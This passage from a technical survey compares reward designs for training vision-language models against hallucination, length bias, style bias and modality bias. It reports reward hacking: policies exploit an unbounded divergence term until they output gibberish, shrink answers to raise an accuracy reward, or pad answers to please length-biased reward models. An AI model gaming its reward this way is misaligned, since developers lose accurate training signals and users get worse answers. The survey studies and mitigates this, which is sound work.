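| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, hardest questions | 85.10 | 85.23 | 85.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | POPE, random objects | 88.83 | 88.93 | 90.55 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | POPE, hardest questions | 86.43 | 86.47 | 87.03 |

The image pairs helped the newer model on both kinds of question, but made no real difference to the older model on the hardest questions, where habit is most misleading. Xing and colleagues argue that a retrieved photograph gives a better training signal than a crop, but their results tables don't include mDPO, so the claim remains untested.

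### Penalizing confidence without the image

A cropped image still gives the model some visual information. In *Staying VIGILant*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead block text tokens from attending to image tokens in every layer, which leaves the input unchanged but cuts the answer off from the image. Their method, VIGIL, uses the same loss that mDPO applies to its image pairs, with this blind condition in place of the crop. The loss penalizes the model if a preferred answer stays just as likely in the blind condition. VIGIL also trains on "hard negatives", rejected answers in which the reference model has added plausible details that are not in the image.

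The total loss is

loss = loss_DPO + λ · α · loss_blind, with α = 1 − tanh(|gap|)

The factor α weakens the term when the answer already depends on the image. For a gap of 0.21 it is 0.79, and for a gap of 1.50 it is 0.09. Because α uses the absolute value of the gap, it switches the term off even when the gap is strongly negative, meaning that the image makes the preferred answer less likely. If the log probabilities are sums over all tokens, as in ordinary DPO, the term would also hardly affect long answers. An answer of 50 tokens needs only a 6% higher probability per token to reach a gap of 3, where α is 0.005.

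Xiao and colleagues tested VIGIL on Qwen2.5-VL at 7B and 72B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL2.5-26B. On POPE's hardest questions it beat DPO by 4.1 points for the smaller Qwen model and by 5.3 for the larger. With InternVL2.5, the hallucination rate on AMBER was 22.3%, compared with 29.8% after DPO. Scores on general benchmarks rose slightly as well. The ablation used the 7B Qwen model, and higher is better in both columns:

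| Version | POPE, random objects | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 88.5 | 46.5 |
| Without the blind comparison | 85.3 | 43.1 |
| Without hard negatives | 86.5 | 44.2 |
| Without the gate | 87.4 | 45.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 86.2 | 42.5 |

Removing the blind comparison hurt performance most. Training with hard negatives alone gave a lower POPE score than ordinary DPO, so hard negatives seem to help on POPE only when combined with the blind comparison. Xiao and colleagues also sorted POPE questions by how much the model's predictions changed without the image. VIGIL beat DPO by only 0.7 points on the questions where the image mattered least and by 9.3 where it mattered most, as expected if the method works as intended.

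However, some of the published numbers are unreliable. The paper reports identical scores for two base models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on POPE's hardest questions at all four stages of comparison (80.5, 82.8, 84.2 and 86.9). One table also reports a 5.7-point advantage over DPO on random objects, using a DPO score of 82.8, but two other tables give that score as 86.2, which would reduce the advantage to 2.3 points. The method needs independent replication.

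### A divergence term and its collapse

These three methods work with fixed preference pairs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning on problems with a known answer in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and examined 200 of its mistakes by hand. The model had misread the image in 67% of them, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

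Their method, PAPO, keeps the reward for a correct answer and adds a term to the training objective:

objective = GRPO objective + γ · KL( π(answer | image) ‖ π(answer | masked image) )

The masked image has a random 60% of its patches blacked out. This term pushes the policy's outputs with the full image away from its outputs with the masked one, whereas the usual KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. Wang and colleagues estimate the term from each sampled answer as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the answer's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked image. If we treat the masked image as no image, then for the correct reading of the kitchen, "no" has a ratio of 4.5 and contributes 2.0, and "yes" has a ratio of 0.125 and contributes 1.2. The estimate therefore rises when the image changes an answer's probability in either direction.

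| Base model | GRPO | GRPO with PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.8% | 49.3% |

The table gives average accuracy over eight visual reasoning benchmarks. For the 7B model, about 60% of the gain came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The abstract's largest figures, relative improvements of 17.5% overall and 19.1% on the tasks that depend most on the image, come from a comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the usual KL penalty. That baseline collapsed late in training, so the comparison favors PAPO. The main benchmarks all use questions with one short correct answer, so they don't show whether PAPO reduces invented details in descriptions.

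The KL divergence has no upper limit, and the policy can exploit this, which is a form of reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.04 for the 3B model, average accuracy fell to 34.4%. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02, a setting that worked well for the 3B model. After the collapse, the 7B model wrote unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning.

Just before the collapse, entropy rose for both the full and the masked image. Wang and colleagues therefore penalized both entropies, which makes it harder for the policy to widen the divergence by producing near-random text. With γ at 0.02, the 7B model then reached 61.7%, compared with 61.1% when they penalized only the full-image entropy and 60.4% when they strengthened the usual KL penalty instead. Penalizing only the masked-image entropy delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With γ at 0.04, no version of the remedy prevented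 the collapse.

Using a completely black image brought smaller gains and a faster collapse than using a partly masked one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the black image teaches the model to attend to the original image regardless of its content. The policy can tell a photograph from a black rectangle without reading any detail in it, but has to compare their content when the second image is a partly masked copy.

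### Rewarding a fall in uncertainty

VES-RFT, a method from CVPR 2026, rewards the model when seeing the image makes it less uncertain. According to *Supplementary Materials for "VES-RFT"*, the method handles a yes/no question by adding up the probabilities of words such as "yes" and "correct" at the start of the answer, and separately those of words such as "no" and "incorrect". It then compares the entropy of this two-way choice with and without the image. For descriptions, it treats each of 80 common object categories as a separate yes/no choice.

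The kitchen example shows the danger in this measure. Entropy falls by 0.18 when the model correctly sees that there is no refrigerator, but by 0.44 when it mistakes the cupboard for one, because the mistake agrees with what it already expected. The supplement acknowledges that the reward "by itself does not guarantee factual correctness" and adds a second reward from a verifier:

r = r_verifier + λ · r_entropy, with λ = 1

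For yes/no questions, the verifier compares the answer with the label. For descriptions, it uses a hallucination score based on the objects in the image. The entropy reward needs no labels, but the complete method does.

VES-RFT raised accuracy on POPE from 82.0% to 87.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 84.8% to 88.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reported rise in Qwen's F1, from 70.9 to 85.6, can't be right, because POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions and an accuracy of 84.8% therefore implies an F1 of at least 82. With blurred and partly covered images, accuracy was still about 6 points higher for LLaVA and 3 points higher for Qwen with VES-RFT than without it. These comparisons are between the original models and the full method, so they don't isolate the effect of the entropy reward. Rewarding correct yes/no answers could have raised POPE scores on its own.

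### Rewarding attention to the image

A reward can also use the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, studied long chains of reasoning on two benchmarks and found that more than 70% of the errors came right after uncertain transitions, often marked by words such as "however". The model paid less attention to the image at these points, and the difference between accurate and hallucinated words was clearest in layers 11 to 20.

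V-STAR identifies high-entropy tokens and measures the share of attention that goes to the image in certain layers. Each token earns 0.40 if the share is above a high threshold, 0.20 if it is above only a middle one, and nothing otherwise. The average of these scores, plus a bonus for attention to the image throughout the answer, is added to the reward for a correct final answer. After the model's first answer, a second component, forced reflection, inserts an instruction to reconsider. It then deletes the instruction from the training text so that the model learns to reconsider unprompted.

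| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMHalu (hallucination) | RealWorldQA | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 68.8 | 59.2 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.81 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Attention reward, no forced reflection | 3.92 | 71.7 | 67.3 |
| Forced reflection, no attention reward | 3.99 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| V-STAR (both) | 4.12 | 72.6 | 68.9 |

In Qian and colleagues' tests, the attention reward scored only 0.11 points above the reward for correct answers alone on the hallucination benchmark, though they describe it as especially effective against hallucination. Rewarding correct answers alone had already brought a gain of 0.31. The attention reward's benefit was clearer in geometry. Forced reflection without the attention reward did about as well on all three benchmarks.

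Attention weights may not show what caused an answer. Information from the image moves into the text tokens in early layers, so a later word can rely on the image without attending to it directly, while attention to a patch of blank wall may contribute nothing. Qian and colleagues found a correlation between drops in attention and errors, but a hard question could cause both. And once attention is rewarded, the policy can increase it without making better use of what it attends to. V-STAR counts the attention only if it covers a minimum number of image tokens, but doesn't check whether those tokens are relevant to the question.

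Blocking attention to the image, as VIGIL does, is a better test of whether the image caused the answer. If the answer is just as likely with attention blocked, the model did not need the image to produce it, however much attention the image received.

### Tying dependence to correctness

Several methods can stop a dependence term from rewarding confident misreadings. The DPO methods apply the term only to preferred answers, so it is only as reliable as the preference labels. If the preferred description of the Opera House includes the invented fireworks, training on the image pairs leads the model to mention fireworks when given that photograph.

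The reinforcement learning methods add a reward for correct answers. With V-STAR's reward, for example, a wrong answer with strong attention to the image can receive 0.40 at its uncertain points, well below the 1 point for a correct answer. But on a hard question, every answer in a GRPO group may be wrong. The correctness rewards are then all zero, and the attention reward influences which wrong answer becomes more likely. Multiplying the two rewards would prevent this, as in the training of R1-Reward, where consistency was rewarded only if the choice was right. However, the model would then learn nothing from questions it always gets wrong.

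Xiao and colleagues emphasise the opposite problem, that a reward for correctness alone also reinforces right answers the model guessed without using the image. This is a good reason to use both kinds of reward, but some correct answers should not depend on the image. If someone shows a photograph of the Sydney Opera House and asks who designed the Sydney Opera House, the question already names the building, so a model should be just as confident of "Jørn Utzon" without the photograph. A penalty on confidence without the image discourages this.

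There is little sign of such damage so far. Xiao and colleagues report that VIGIL preserved performance on two text-only benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of arithmetic. Wang and colleagues gave their PAPO models text-only questions paired with images of random noise, and accuracy was similar to or better than that of models trained without the term. Neither test covers questions about a photograph that the model could answer from knowledge alone, where the conflict would be most direct.

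Misreading the image is harder to fix. PAPO training rewarded both correct answers and dependence on the image, but when Wang and colleagues repeated their error analysis afterward, perception errors had fallen by only 30.5%.

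## Penalties for length, style and text-only shortcuts

The remaining part of the composite reward is the bias penalty, but papers use the word "bias" for several faults. A reward model has a length bias if its scores depend partly on how long an answer is, and a style bias if it favours the phrasing of particular models. It relies on a text-only shortcut if it picks the better answer from the wording alone. "Modality bias" usually refers to a fault in the policy, which may answer from the text alone or describe the image and neglect the question. Social bias is prejudice about the people in a picture. Only length is easy to penalise directly in the reward, because a program can count tokens. For the other faults, developers mostly change the training data or the loss.

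### Why preference training rewards length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a paper on text models, attributes length bias to annotators who unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that people find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this association, and the policy then pads its answers with repetition and elaborate formatting. The survey also describes a similar fault in vision-language models that reason step by step, which sometimes repeat a problem's premises or add empty text that resembles careful deduction. Padding does more harm in answers about images because it can add hallucinations, so LLaVA-RLHF included a length penalty.

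Overall accuracy can hide a length bias. If the chosen answer were longer in 70 of 100 test pairs, a reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right 70% of the time. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore reports accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen answer and pairs with a longer rejected one. The model in this example would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. *Beyond Reward Hacking* tests for length bias by having the reward model rank 50 answers to each prompt and comparing the average length at each rank.

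Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can reverse it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every text reward model it examined. An older model did no better than chance on answers of normal length, but usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a correct one. Adding a length penalty to one of these newer models would make the fault worse, so it makes sense to measure the direction of the bias first.

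### When answers get shorter

Rewarding correct answers can shorten them without any length penalty. Radha Gulhane and Sathish Reddy Indurthi of Zoom observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*. They used 21,192 questions, about three-quarters of which have an answer that a rule can check, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. The rest are open-ended. Their reward, HARMO, is

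R = R_accuracy + R_length + R_format

HARMO sets R_accuracy with a rule that marks the answer right or wrong if the question is checkable, and with the score from a 7B reward model trained on preferences if it is open-ended. Because HARMO uses one or the other instead of adding them, good writing cannot offset a wrong number on a checkable question. The format term rewards answers that follow the required layout.

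During training without the length term, the accuracy reward rose while answers became steadily shorter. Gulhane and Indurthi call this reward hacking through brevity and say that the short answers were often incomplete. The rising reward suggests that brevity did little harm to overall accuracy on the training questions, though it may have made some answers less accurate.

Their remedy compares each wrong answer with the shortest correct answer to the same question:

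R_length = −min( max(L_min − L, 0), P_max ) for a wrong answer, and 0 for a correct one

L is the answer's length, L_min is the length of the shortest correct answer in the group, and P_max is the largest possible penalty. If the policy writes two correct answers of 180 and 240 tokens and two wrong ones of 60 and 300 tokens, only the 60-token answer gets a penalty. If that penalty is 0.5 and a correct answer earns 1, the four rewards are 1, 1, −0.5 and 0. HARMO subtracts the group's mean but, unlike standard GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The 60-token answer has an advantage of −0.88 and the 300-token answer has −0.38. Without the penalty, both would have had −0.5.

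This rule never discourages a short correct answer, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty per token. But lengthening a wrong answer can remove the penalty without improving the answer, and a group with no correct answer provides no minimum length. The paper says the penalty promotes conciseness and controls verbosity, but the formula penalizes only answers that are too short. The paper does not give the value of P_max. If lengths are in tokens and P_max is 1 or less, a wrong answer that is one token too short gets the same penalty as one that is 100 tokens too short.

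The ablation adds one part of the reward at a time. Each score is the average of three training runs:

| Reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.8 | 21.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| Accuracy | 40.4 | 25.5 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 31.0 | 42.5 |
| Accuracy and format | 41.9 | 25.9 | 67.4 | 48.0 | 32.1 | 43.1 |
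| Accuracy, format and length | 44.5 | 24.1 | 68.0 | 47.1 | 31.6 | 43.1 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 9.5% for the 3B model, which is a relative gain equal to 3.7 points. The model had already reached it before the length penalty was added. The training curves show that the penalty kept answers from shrinking, but it left average accuracy unchanged. Scores rose by 2.6 points on MathVerse and 0.6 on MathVista, and fell on the other three benchmarks. For the 7B model, the full reward raised the average by 1.7 points, or 3.6%.

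The evidence is better for combining rules with a learned score. The average on the three mathematics benchmarks was 42.3 when the learned reward model scored every question, and 45.1 when rules scored the checkable ones. Gulhane and Indurthi attribute the lower score to the reward model rating verbose explanations above correct ones, but they did not measure this effect. They also tried replacing the reward model with a lightweight text-embedding model, with 22 million parameters, that compares open-ended answers with reference answers. Combined with the rules, this model gave an average of 43.8.

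None of these benchmarks measures hallucination, so it isn't known whether the longer answers contained more invented details. For image descriptions, LLaVA-RLHF heavily penalizes every token, which encourages shorter answers, the opposite of HARMO's penalty. A penalty that preserves the reasoning steps in a geometry problem may not suit captions.

### Reward models that barely need the image

A reward model can ignore the image and still look accurate. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models from InternVL2-8B on three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V supplied the preferences. RLHF-V contains human corrections. The creators of POVID made rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into good ones. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other reward models on the same pairs without the images. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs from the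 same dataset:

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images in both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. The last row shows that even the models trained with images could do most of the task without them.

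Length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, but in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, presumably because inserting a hallucination usually adds words. A model that judged by length alone would fall far short of the accuracies in the table. When Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs for length, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy, so they must have used other cues. In POVID, for instance, the inserted hallucinations often add details the question did not ask about, and the reward models learned to penalize such details whether or not they were true.

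The result for RLHF-V is more surprising, because its corrected answers differ from the originals mainly in their claims about the image. Some of the text-only accuracy may come from useful knowledge, since a judge familiar with a model's usual mistakes could often guess which details the model had invented. But this knowledge may not help with answers from a different model, and it doesn't help when an unusual claim is true.

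Reward models that rely on such cues do worse on unfamiliar data. Their average accuracy was 91.4% on familiar data but 68.1% on pairs from the two datasets they had not trained on. The model trained on POVID ranked only 47.8% of RLHF-V pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. This may be partly because its training pairs favoured shorter answers, while the test pairs favoured longer ones. Differences in the amount of data do not seem to explain these failures. VLFeedback, the largest dataset, produced the reward model that transferred best, but reducing it from 79,000 questions to 3,000 barely lowered accuracy on the other two datasets.

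Li and colleagues also used the text-only models to divide the unfamiliar pairs into those that could be ranked correctly from text and those that could not. The ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group. Part of this gap may come from pairs that are difficult for any judge, but its size suggests that the two kinds of model rely on much the same cues.

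#### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The remedy is to train two reward models side by side, one with the image and one without. For each pair, the loss of the model that sees the image is multiplied by

weight = loss_text / (loss_text + loss_image)

loss_text and loss_image are the usual pairwise losses of the text-only model and the model with the image. Suppose the model with the image gives both answers the same score, so its loss is 0.69. If the text-only model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is about 0.15. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, its loss is 2.13 and the weight is about 0.75, so the second pair counts almost five times as much. The developer discards the text-only model after training, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than before.

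The weight can't distinguish a pair that needs the image from a pair with the wrong label, since the text-only model may fail on either. Still, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller reward models, with 2B and 4B parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

Li and colleagues then used InternVL2-8B to generate 64 answers to each benchmark question and used the reward models to select the best. GPT-4o graded the selected answers. For MMHal-Bench, it also received the image, which the original grading procedure does not allow.

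| Training data for the reward model | LLaVA-Bench, ordinary | LLaVA-Bench, reweighted | MMHal-Bench, ordinary | MMHal-Bench, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 80.5 | 84.7 | 3.70 | 3.74 |
| POVID | 69.6 | 73.8 | 3.43 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 73.1 | 79.6 | 3.55 | 3.61 |

Without any selection, the scores were 73.3 and 3.26. On LLaVA-Bench, choosing among 64 answers with the ordinary POVID model scored worse than taking a single answer. Reweighting improved every score, although the gains on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench were small except for POVID. These tests did not use reinforcement learning, which is a harder test of a reward model than picking from a fixed set of answers.

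### Style and position

Preference data can also link quality to writing style. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, give the MM-RLHF dataset as an example. A fixed group of models wrote its answers, and the chosen ones often came from the stronger models. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour the stronger models' style regardless of whether the answer is right about the image. A policy could then earn a higher reward by copying that style.

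To avoid this, they have one model, picked at random from a pool of six ranging from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to GPT-5, write all the candidate answers to a question. GPT-5.2 then scores the answers using a reference answer, first all together and then one at a time. They keep only the pairs that have the same order in both rounds. The second round guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list.

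The rule of one writer per question has an exception when all the candidates are poor. A randomly selected commercial model, given access to the reference answer, then writes a better one. In these pairs, the chosen answer again comes from a different and probably stronger model, though varying the writer should make any single style less useful as a cue. If all the candidates are good, the original model writes worse ones from a noisy version of the image, so the style stays the same.

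In a comparison at equal size, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on 50,000 of these pairs and another on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF:

| Training pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| One writer per question | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |

The model trained on MM-RLHF did very well on MM-RLHF's own test but was close to guessing on VL-RewardBench. A style shortcut would produce this gap, but the two tests also differ in their questions, judges and use of reference answers. None of the main ablations changes only the number of writers, so the share of the improvement that comes from removing style bias is unknown. In a further test, training LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO on preference pairs built with the full reward model raised its MMHal-Bench score from 2.93 to 3.18. Pairs built with InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward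 raised it to 3.11.

Position bias may also have distorted one of the best published results for a reward model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original evaluation of R1-Reward always put the better answer first, so a model that tended to pick the first answer would have looked accurate. They also found that many of R1-Reward's responses fell into repetitive loops and gave no usable verdict. When they tested the released model themselves, its accuracy was 57.5% on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, compared with the published 85.7%, and 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 82.2%.

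These figures come from the developers of a competing model, so an independent test would help to check them. If the figures are right, R1-Reward has no lead on hallucination. A fixed answer order could also have skewed its developers' comparison of reward-model designs, because only a design that reads two answers side by side can benefit from one. Presenting each pair in both orders would remove the advantage.

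### Rejected answers that ignore the image or the question

Preference pairs can also target modality bias in the policy. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, give the example of a model asked whether a polar bear in a photograph is white. A model that relies on text may say that it is brown, as most bears are. A model with the opposite fault relies too much on the image, so when asked only whether a house is on the left, it may also describe a car and other details.

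To create examples of both faults, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer each question in the RLAIF-V dataset twice, once with the image masked and once with the question masked. They paired both answers, as rejected answers, with the chosen answer from RLAIF-V. mDPO's image pairs instead keep the same answer and change the image.

Answers produced in this way are not always bad. If the bear really is brown, the model can guess its colour correctly without the image, and ordinary DPO would then train the policy against a true statement. To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues use a different loss for the new pairs, which they call noise-aware preference optimisation (NaPO):

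loss = (1 − σ(m)^q) / q

Here m is the margin inside σ in the DPO loss, and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this loss becomes the DPO loss, −log σ(m). A higher q reduces the influence of pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to the label, since those labels are more likely to be wrong. The size of the gradient with respect to m is σ(m)^q · (1 − σ(m)). For a pair with σ(m) at 0.1, this is 0.90 under DPO and 0.28 with q at 0.5. However, a higher q also makes the policy learn more slowly from pairs where the label is right and the policy is wrong. During training, q starts at 0.5 and falls as the average margin in a batch grows.

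The following results compare NaPO with DPO and mDPO, both trained on the original RLAIF-V pairs. Lower is better in every column except VLind-Bench, which measures how well a model resists language priors.

| Model and training | VLind-Bench, language priors | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | AMBER hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 53.6% | 36.4% | 54% |
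| 7B, DPO | 25.4 | 32.0% | 23.4% | 38% |
| 7B, mDPO | 0.4 | 35.3% | 22.4% | 42% |
| 7B, NaPO with the new pairs | 44.0 | 25.7% | 20.7% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.9 | 53.3% | 37.6% | 47% |
| 13B, DPO | 21.2 | 25.8% | 19.9% | 35% |
| 13B, mDPO | 16.9 | 30.3% | 18.1% | 30% |
| 13B, NaPO with the new pairs | 25.1 | 23.7% | 19.0% | 33% |

NaPO gave the best result on every measure at 7B. Coverage on AMBER rose from 51.0% to 54.1%, so the drop in hallucination there did not come from describing less. At 13B, the model trained with mDPO hallucinated less on AMBER and MMHal-Bench, even though it became worse at resisting language priors. Hallucination therefore has causes other than reliance on text, and a method can reduce it without reducing that reliance.

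Because the new dataset adds two rejected answers to each original pair, the improvement could have come from having more data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using only one of the three kinds of pair in each batch, which kept the total the same as in RLAIF-V. The 7B model still scored 40.9 on language priors and invented objects in 28.3% of its answers on Object HalBench, so the kind of pair mattered as well as the number. When they replaced NaPO with DPO on the full dataset, the language-prior score was 32.2 and the rate of invented objects was 29.0%, which supports the switch to NaPO.

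They conclude that answers written without the question suppress hallucination better than answers written without the image. The two results on Object HalBench, 26.3% and 28.0%, differ by about five answers out of 300, which is too small a difference to support that conclusion.

### Social bias about the people pictured

A model with a gender bias might describe a woman photographed in hospital scrubs as a nurse but a man in the same clothes as a doctor. The reward formulas for LLaVA-RLHF, FGAIF, CSR, V-STAR and HARMO contain no term that penalizes such a difference. Any bias penalties they do have concern length.

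The closest equivalent is a general rating for ethics. VLFeedback and MM-RLHF both include one, and GPT-5.2 scores answers for *DT2IT-MRM* on six criteria, including ethics. But these ratings cover many kinds of harm and are usually combined into a single ranking, so a reward model would struggle to learn about stereotypes in particular. Zhang and colleagues cite research on social bias in vision-language models like CLIP, and distinguish it from their own work on modality bias.

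A grounding term might catch some cases. A claim-checking judge could reject "nurse" because scrubs alone do not identify a profession, unless the judge is biased by the same stereotype. An object detector would only confirm that a person is present, so it would not flag the word.

A more direct penalty could compare the policy's answers to two versions of a photograph that differ only in the person's apparent gender or ethnicity, and lower the reward for any difference the question does not justify. This penalty would conflict with a reward for dependence on the image. If the policy outputs "nurse" for one version and "doctor" for the other, its answer depends on the image, so a term that measures only dependence could reward the stereotype.

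## Combining the terms into one reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single number for each answer, so a developer with a preference score, a check against the image and a length penalty has to choose how to combine them. That choice can determine whether training encourages or discourages mentioning an object that isn't in the image, even when the check detects the error.

Suppose the policy writes four descriptions of the same photograph. The table shows made-up scores for each description and the results of combining them under three simple rules. The evasive description ("This photograph shows an outdoor scene") gets full marks for grounding because it claims almost nothing.

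| Answer | Preference | Grounding | Length penalty | Plain sum | Sum of standardised terms | Gate on grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.2 |
| Long, with one invented object | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 2.35 | −2.13 | 0 |
| Medium length and correct | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| Evasive | −1.2 | 1.00 | 0.0 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −1.2 |

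### Adding the terms with fixed weights

The plain sum is the general formula for a composite reward with every weight set to 1. Under this sum, the answer with the invented object scores 0.45 points higher than the medium one, because its preference score is 1 point higher and it loses only 0.25 points for the invented object and 0.3 for the extra length. Its advantage under GRPO is +1.08, so training makes the invention more likely. The short correct answer has an advantage of −0.12 and becomes slightly less likely.

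A larger grounding weight can reverse this. The medium answer overtakes the long one once the weight exceeds 2.8, and the short answer overtakes it at 5.6. Above 11.2, even the evasive answer beats the one with the invented detail. The right weight depends on the use. A doctor reading a description of an X-ray may prefer no answer to an invented finding, but someone sorting holiday photographs would probably accept one mistake in an otherwise good description.

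These thresholds apply to only one reward model. Reward models trained on other data, or for longer, can spread their scores more or less widely. If the preference scores of the same four answers were twice as far apart, the medium answer would need a grounding weight of 6.8 to get the highest combined reward. A weight copied from another paper can therefore have quite a different effect.

### Standardising each term first

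To standardise a term, the developer subtracts its mean over the group and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every term the same spread. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.17 for preference, 0.11 for grounding and 0.16 for the length penalty. Standardising therefore ranks the answers in the same order as a plain sum with weights of 1 on preference, 10.8 on grounding and 7.1 on the length penalty. The answer with the invention falls from first place to last, partly because of the length penalty. Without the penalty, this long answer would score −0.45, above the evasive answer at −0.88.

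As when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the drawback is that a tiny difference can count as much as a large one. If the long answer had scored 0.99 for grounding instead of 0.75, its standardised score would still be −1.73, because the other three answers are tied at 1.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, standardise over a whole training batch, which reduces this problem because one unusual group has little effect on the batch's standard deviation. They trained Gemma3-4B to give a box or a point for each important object it mentions while reasoning. A small vision-language model matches these objects to a list of reference objects. The grounding term then measures localisation, using either the overlap between the boxes or whether the points fall inside the right objects. Because the list is incomplete, the term doesn't penalise objects that match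 nothing on it, so the policy can name things that are not in the image without penalty.

The other terms are a point for a correct answer, two small format rewards with weights of 0.1, and a penalty of 1 for an answer cut off at the length limit. Zhang and colleagues note that these sparse rewards and the grounding score have different scales, so they normalise the two parts separately:

R = N(answer, format and truncation) + 0.5 · N(grounding)

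N stands for normalisation over the batch. Because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, the batch mean cancels and only the division by the standard deviation matters. A difference of one standard deviation in grounding counts half as much as a difference of one standard deviation in the other part.

The balance between raw scores can still shift during training. If half the answers in a batch are correct, the correctness score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a correct answer is worth 2 points after normalisation (ignoring the small format terms). If 90% are correct, the standard deviation is 0.3 and a correct answer is worth 3.3 points. Correctness therefore counts for more as the policy improves, unless the spread of the grounding scores also shrinks.

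The table shows accuracy with and without the grounding term, averaged over four attempts per question:

| Benchmark | Boxes, without the term | Boxes, with the term | Points, without the term | Points, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 37.2% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| CountQA (counting) | 10.7% | 11.2% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 66.8% | 68.1% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
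| EmbSpatial (spatial relations) | 57.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| SpatialMQA (spatial relations) | 37.6% | 38.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial relations) | 34.9% | 37.7% | 37.0% | 37.0% |

The grounding term improved results on all six benchmarks when used with boxes, by 1.6 points on average, but made no overall difference when used with points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the point score is a coarser signal because it changes only when a point crosses an object's edge.

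Most of the improvement over the original model came from fine-tuning on reasoning with locations and from the reward for correct answers. On MultihopSpatial, for example, Gemma3-4B started at 22.7% and reached 34.9% before any gain from the grounding term. Versions trained to reason without locations did far worse, but their answers got steadily shorter during reinforcement learning, so they make a weak baseline. The experiments don't include a version that adds the raw scores or one with a weight other than 0.5, so they can't show whether the separate normalisation helped.

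### Multiplying one term by another

Multiplying the terms can limit how far a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. In the four-answer example, however, preference times grounding is 1.5 for the long answer and 1.0 for the medium one, so the long answer still scores higher despite its invention. Multiplication also needs terms that are never negative, because when the preference score is negative, worse grounding raises the product. If the evasive answer had a grounding score of 0.5 instead of 1, its product would rise from −1.2 to −0.6.

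Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, use a form of multiplication to reward reasoning. Their benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions about images, each with a list of reference reasoning steps. Its main metric, Match F1, combines the share of a model's steps that match a reference step with the share of reference steps the model covers. The Causal Process Reward uses a similar score during training:

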